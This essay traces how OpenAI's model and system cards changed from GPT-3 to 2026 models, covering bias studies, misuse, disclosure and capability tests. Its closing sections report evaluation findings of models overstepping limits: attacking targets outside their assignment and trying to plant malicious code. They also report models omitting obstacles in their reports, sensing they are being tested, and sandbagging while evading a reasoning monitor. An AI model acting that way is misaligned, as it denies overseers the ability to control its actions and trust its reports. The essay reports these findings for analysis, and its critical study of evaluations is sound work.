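With 100 continuations, chance could easily move the 66% figure by nine percentage points either way, but it can't plausibly explain a gap of about 50 points. The prompt sounds like the start of a joke, and some jokes are violent, but that doesn't sufficiently explain the gap either, because it should affect the results for Christians too. The count does not separate stories in which Muslims attack people from stories in which people attack Muslims, so 66% is not the rate at which GPT-3 portrayed Muslims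 as violent. It is still much more useful to a developer than OpenAI's list of words, because it gives a rate and a comparison.

Lucy and Bamman (2021) found that the topics of stories written by GPT-3 changed with the gender of the character in the prompt. Their test is closer to a real use than asking the model to complete "The detective was a", since AI Dungeon was already selling interactive fiction written by GPT-3. A player who chose a female character might get a different kind of adventure without knowing it.

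### American values

Johnson and colleagues tested for a bias that counting words would miss. They hypothesized that a model trained mainly on American text would shift the values in other texts towards American ones. They gave GPT-3 laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries, asked it to summarize them, and checked whether the summaries kept the values of the originals. Where they could, they compared the changes with the World Values Survey, which asks people in 120 countries about their beliefs.

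Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) revisited their data in a retrospective, *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*. GPT-3 presented Australia's firearms policy, which the original text justified by public safety, as a threat to liberty. It turned a feminist argument by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice based on traditional ideas of men and women, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a case for controlling immigration. GPT-3 better preserved the values in documents from the United Nations and UNESCO. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because many countries had negotiated the wording.

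The firearms case fits the hypothesis well, because liberty is a standard theme in American arguments about guns. The other two fit less well, since traditional views of women and opposition to immigration are common in many countries. GPT-3 also made many ordinary mistakes, and a bad summary can change a text's values by accident. The case for an American bias would be much stronger if GPT-3 preserved the values of comparable American texts when summarizing them but not those of the foreign texts. The United Nations documents are only a partial substitute for American texts, since GPT-3 may have handled them better just because their language is formal and repetitive.

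The study also can't show how often such changes happened, only that they could. In the thesis *Measuring the Machine* (2026), Johnson notes that the outputs in its table of results highlight cases where GPT-3 altered or inverted the values of the original.

Johnson and colleagues tested GPT-3 between June and October 2021, and noticed in July that its answers had improved markedly. The version they studied no longer exists, so nobody can repeat the experiment on it. The retrospective treats that version as a historical artefact, useful as a baseline for judging what later training changed.

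## From GPT-3's card to system cards, 2021–2026

OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 card after only three months of experience with API customers. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) drew on almost two years of it and concluded that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most.

OpenAI had designed its rules and detection tools with particular attention to influence operations, in which governments or political groups spread misleading text. It stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, but their aims were much more varied. Some were advertising dubious medical products, and others were role-playing racist fantasies.

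In 2020, one of the constraints OpenAI suggested to developers was a cap on the length of outputs. OpenAI had imposed caps because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. After a pilot study with longer texts, it found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading content were the greater risk.

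OpenAI also admitted that it had filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it had at first treated the model as an internal research artefact rather than a product. Its 2020 filter favoured pages that resembled WebText, Wikipedia and books, so a well-written racist essay could have passed. For later models, OpenAI built classifiers to find and remove hate speech, erotica, violence, harassment and text about self-harm. It warned that such filtering can create its own biases. For example, a classifier that mistakes the word "gay" for an insult would remove harmless writing by and about gay people.

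Academic tests were a poor guide to the misuse OpenAI was seeing. Some were too narrow. OpenAI gave the example of a test that measures only gender bias in occupations, much like the first gender test in its own GPT-3 paper.

The review is good evidence that OpenAI encountered kinds of misuse it had not expected, but it is a poor guide to how common each kind was. OpenAI did not say how many customers or incidents it had examined to find those hundreds of actors, and it could count only the misuse it detected. It said it was exploring ways to publish statistics on incidents that year.

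### From approval to monitoring

OpenAI ended the waiting list for the API in November 2021, saying it had become more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. On 25 October 2022 it stopped requiring developers to get approval before launching an application, and on 9 November it stopped requiring them to register one, according to Xu and Mustafaraj, who cite the company's log of policy changes. OpenAI now relied on what it called "outcome-based" monitoring, partly automated and partly manual.

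Monitoring works better for harms that are visible in the text itself, such as spam and abuse. But a summary of a patient's notes that left out an allergy would look like any other summary. Under the old approval system, developers had to tell OpenAI who their end users were, so a reviewer could have asked about this risk before any patient was exposed to it. However, reviewers could ask only about dangers they had thought of, and the 2022 review shows that they had missed many. Dropping approval probably made little difference to spam, but it removed OpenAI's best chance to intervene early in high-stakes uses.

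OpenAI's usage rules became more detailed and then more general again. In January 2024 OpenAI condensed its list of forbidden uses into four universal rules. Xu and Mustafaraj say this made the rules more accessible and flexible, although they had criticized the GPT-3 card for using the vague term "societal harms". The four rules are easier to read, but a developer with a borderline product may find them harder to apply.

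### The InstructGPT card

OpenAI published the InstructGPT card in January 2022, while it still required approval. To turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They wrote examples of good answers and ranked answers from several models, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on both. Many of the prompts came from people trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it might train on their text.

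The card's main addition is its account of these contractors. OpenAI chose them partly for their ability to recognize harmful outputs and partly for how often they agreed with its researchers. The card acknowledges that the contractors' beliefs and backgrounds may have influenced the model, and that the contractors do not represent everyone the model will affect. Most of them spoke English, and nearly all the instructions were in English. Selecting them partly for agreement with the researchers probably narrowed the range of views further.

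OpenAI describes the results in words and gives the numbers in a paper. The contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. InstructGPT also produced less toxic text on one public test and more truthful answers on another.

InstructGPT follows most instructions even when this could cause harm, which OpenAI calls perhaps its greatest limitation relative to GPT-3. When the prompt told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. Which model was more toxic therefore depended on the prompt, which a single toxicity score would not have shown.

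### The GPT-4 system card

In March 2023, OpenAI wrote a 30-page system card for GPT-4, which covers both the model and the safeguards around it. OpenAI organized much of the card by type of risk. Xu and Mustafaraj count 12 safety challenges in it, including hallucination, harmful content, privacy, cybersecurity and overreliance (people's tendency to trust the model too much).

OpenAI studied these risks through red teaming, which it defines as a structured search for flaws, often by people who try to think like attackers. Outside experts took part, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, had early access so it could assess whether GPT-4 might seek power. Like the academics who studied GPT-3 in 2020, the outside experts had access only through the API.

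OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4 with the launched version, a kind of comparison that neither earlier card had included. Before the launch, it had trained the model to refuse forbidden requests and hallucinate less often, and had made it harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its restrictions). OpenAI judged the launched version significantly safer, though it said that the safeguards varied in effectiveness and that the card was not comprehensive. The comparison shows that the safeguards worked to some extent on the prompts OpenAI tried, but not what a determined user could still get with other prompts. Xu and Mustafaraj add that OpenAI did not disclose how accurate its monitoring classifiers were or what data it had used to train the model to refuse.

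OpenAI withheld almost everything about GPT-4's training data, size and energy use, citing competition and safety. Safety is a plausible reason to hide some technical details, but a weaker one for hiding the broad make-up of the training text, which OpenAI had published for GPT-3. The company also disclosed less about its workers. The GPT-4 report mentions "vendor-managed workers" without naming a vendor, although OpenAI had named two in the InstructGPT card 14 months earlier.

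### How disclosure changed from GPT-1 to GPT-4

Xu and Mustafaraj set out to trace such changes across the whole GPT series. They read nine documents on GPT-1 to GPT-4, along with archived usage policies, and looked for nine kinds of information:

- **How OpenAI works:** its organization, how it develops models and how it decides to release them.
- **The model:** its limitations, what OpenAI has done about them and how far anyone can explain the model's behaviour.
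- **Applications:** intended uses, monitoring and likely effects on society.

For each kind of information, they judged how complete and clear it was, and whether OpenAI seemed aware of the social consequences. They found that OpenAI disclosed more over time about limitations and uses, and less about development and release. The exception was information about its organization, which grew from a list of authors in the GPT-1 paper to three pages in the GPT-4 report crediting people for particular jobs. OpenAI said little at any stage about why its models behave as they do.

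The share of pages on limitations and social effects slightly more than doubled, from about 15% of the GPT-3 paper to 36.2% of the GPT-4 report. Xu and Mustafaraj report that limitations took up about 1.5 pages (3.6%) of the first and 17 pages (36.2%) of the second. That tenfold rise in share exaggerates the growth, because they count the same 17 pages as GPT-4's assessment of social effects, which the GPT-3 paper covered in a separate five pages.

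They acknowledge that they also left out OpenAI's blog posts and the models released between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Including the InstructGPT card and the 2022 review would have made the change look more gradual, because OpenAI had already described real misuse and a working safeguard in them. The decline in disclosure about training data is much harder to dispute, since OpenAI gave token counts for five sources in 2020 and none in 2023.

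### The 2026 system cards

Disclosure about risks has kept growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, is more than 70 pages long but describes the training data in one sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering. OpenAI describes the data more fully in a separate document for the European Union.

Much of the card is about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. One test has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Expert virologists averaged 22%, and OpenAI set its warning level at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-6 Astra scored 56%, or 63% if refusals count as correct.

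OpenAI counts refused questions as correct because a model trained to decline dangerous questions may be able to answer some of those it refuses. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, this adjustment raised the score from 63% to 90%, above the warning level of 80%. The adjusted score is an upper limit, since the model would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in this area.

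GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore strengthened its protections against harmful hacking by people misusing the model and by the model acting on its own.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on the models that succeeded GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November. The ratings, as quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), are again Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first released model that OpenAI rates High in AI self-improvement.

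Outside testers sometimes got less reassuring results than OpenAI did. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra was assigned extremely hard hacking problems, but an easier target outside its assignment also held an answer. Astra never attacked that target, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did in 55% of runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute set up simulated hacking problems in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after outside targets, for example by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs.

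A reader who saw only OpenAI's zero would have thought the model safer than it was. The institute's 12% does not predict behaviour in real use either, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. Apollo Research, another outside tester, had only three days. It found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence of good alignment.

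OpenAI never updated the GPT-3 card, but it corrects newer ones. It amended the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September 2026, once to replace health scores that had come from a misconfigured test.

Bias has become much less prominent. None of the GPT-6 Astra card's sections on model safety, health, hallucination or alignment is about how the model treats different social groups. One test includes hateful requests that combine text and images, but it measures whether the model complies with them. OpenAI's 2020 tests, by contrast, measured what GPT-3 associated with women or Muslims when nobody had asked for a stereotype.

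OpenAI also relies less on the card to tell customers what the model is for. It does that on its product pages. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, recommends Astra for the hardest projects and the cheaper Sol for everyday work.

| | GPT-2 card, 2019 | GPT-3 card and paper, 2020 | GPT-4 system card, 2023 | GPT-6 Astra system card, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | AI researchers and practitioners | Developers using the API, then researchers | Left to usage policies | The general public, with stricter rules for under-18s |
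| Excluded uses | Uses that need true text; systems that interact with people, unless the deployer first studies bias | Uses that "cause societal harms" | Left to usage policies | Requests that safety policies disallow, such as help with fraud |
| Training data disclosed | WebText described but not released | Five sources, with sizes and weights | Almost nothing | One general sentence; more in a separate EU summary |
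| Bias measured | Probes, without scores | Gender, race and religion, with scores | Discussed as a risk | No section on it among the main safety tests |
| Dangerous capabilities tested | None in the card | Whether readers could detect its news articles | Several, including power-seeking | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Safeguards tested | A detector of GPT-2's text, about 95% accurate | None | Early and launched versions compared | Resistance to jailbreaks; monitoring |
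| Outside testers | None in the card | None reported | Experts with API access | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Gray Swan |

### The 2020 limitations today

Hallucination remains a problem. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error, and it made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. This test tends to favor newer models because the flagged mistakes came from earlier ones. A new model could score better by making different mistakes, even if it was no more accurate overall.

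Models can also mislead by leaving things out. OpenAI gave them tasks that would normally need a web search, but no working search tool. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz notes that both models in the next release, GPT-6.2, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

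Several limits that came from GPT-3's training data have eased. GPT-3 learned from text alone. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the document for the European Union, reports more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video, though partly as transcripts and captions. It lists no data from physical interaction, so that part of the 2020 warning still applies.

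GPT-6 Astra's newest training data dates from 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model's release, whereas GPT-3's web data was months old when its paper appeared. Astra can also work for much longer. GPT-3 could process at most 2,048 tokens at once, while OpenAI now tests Astra on mathematics problems that take it up to 32,000 tokens to solve.

It is harder to tell how far the dominance of English has declined, because OpenAI calls the data multilingual "with strong English coverage" but gives no percentage to compare with GPT-3's 93%. The EU form also has only broad size bands, and OpenAI ticked the highest one for text, more than 10 trillion tokens. That is at least 20 times what it collected for GPT-3, but the form does not show how much came from Common Crawl, the one large public dataset OpenAI names. Other sources include ChatGPT conversations and text written by earlier GPT models.

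OpenAI admitted that it could barely interpret or predict GPT-3, and a form of this problem remains with recent models. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI checks it for signs of misbehaviour. The check works only if a model needs to write out its reasoning and does so honestly. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any reasoning, could solve about half of the competition mathematics problems that take people 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

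In another test, OpenAI told the models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. According to Mowshowitz, the GPT-6.2 card reports that the newer Astra is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.
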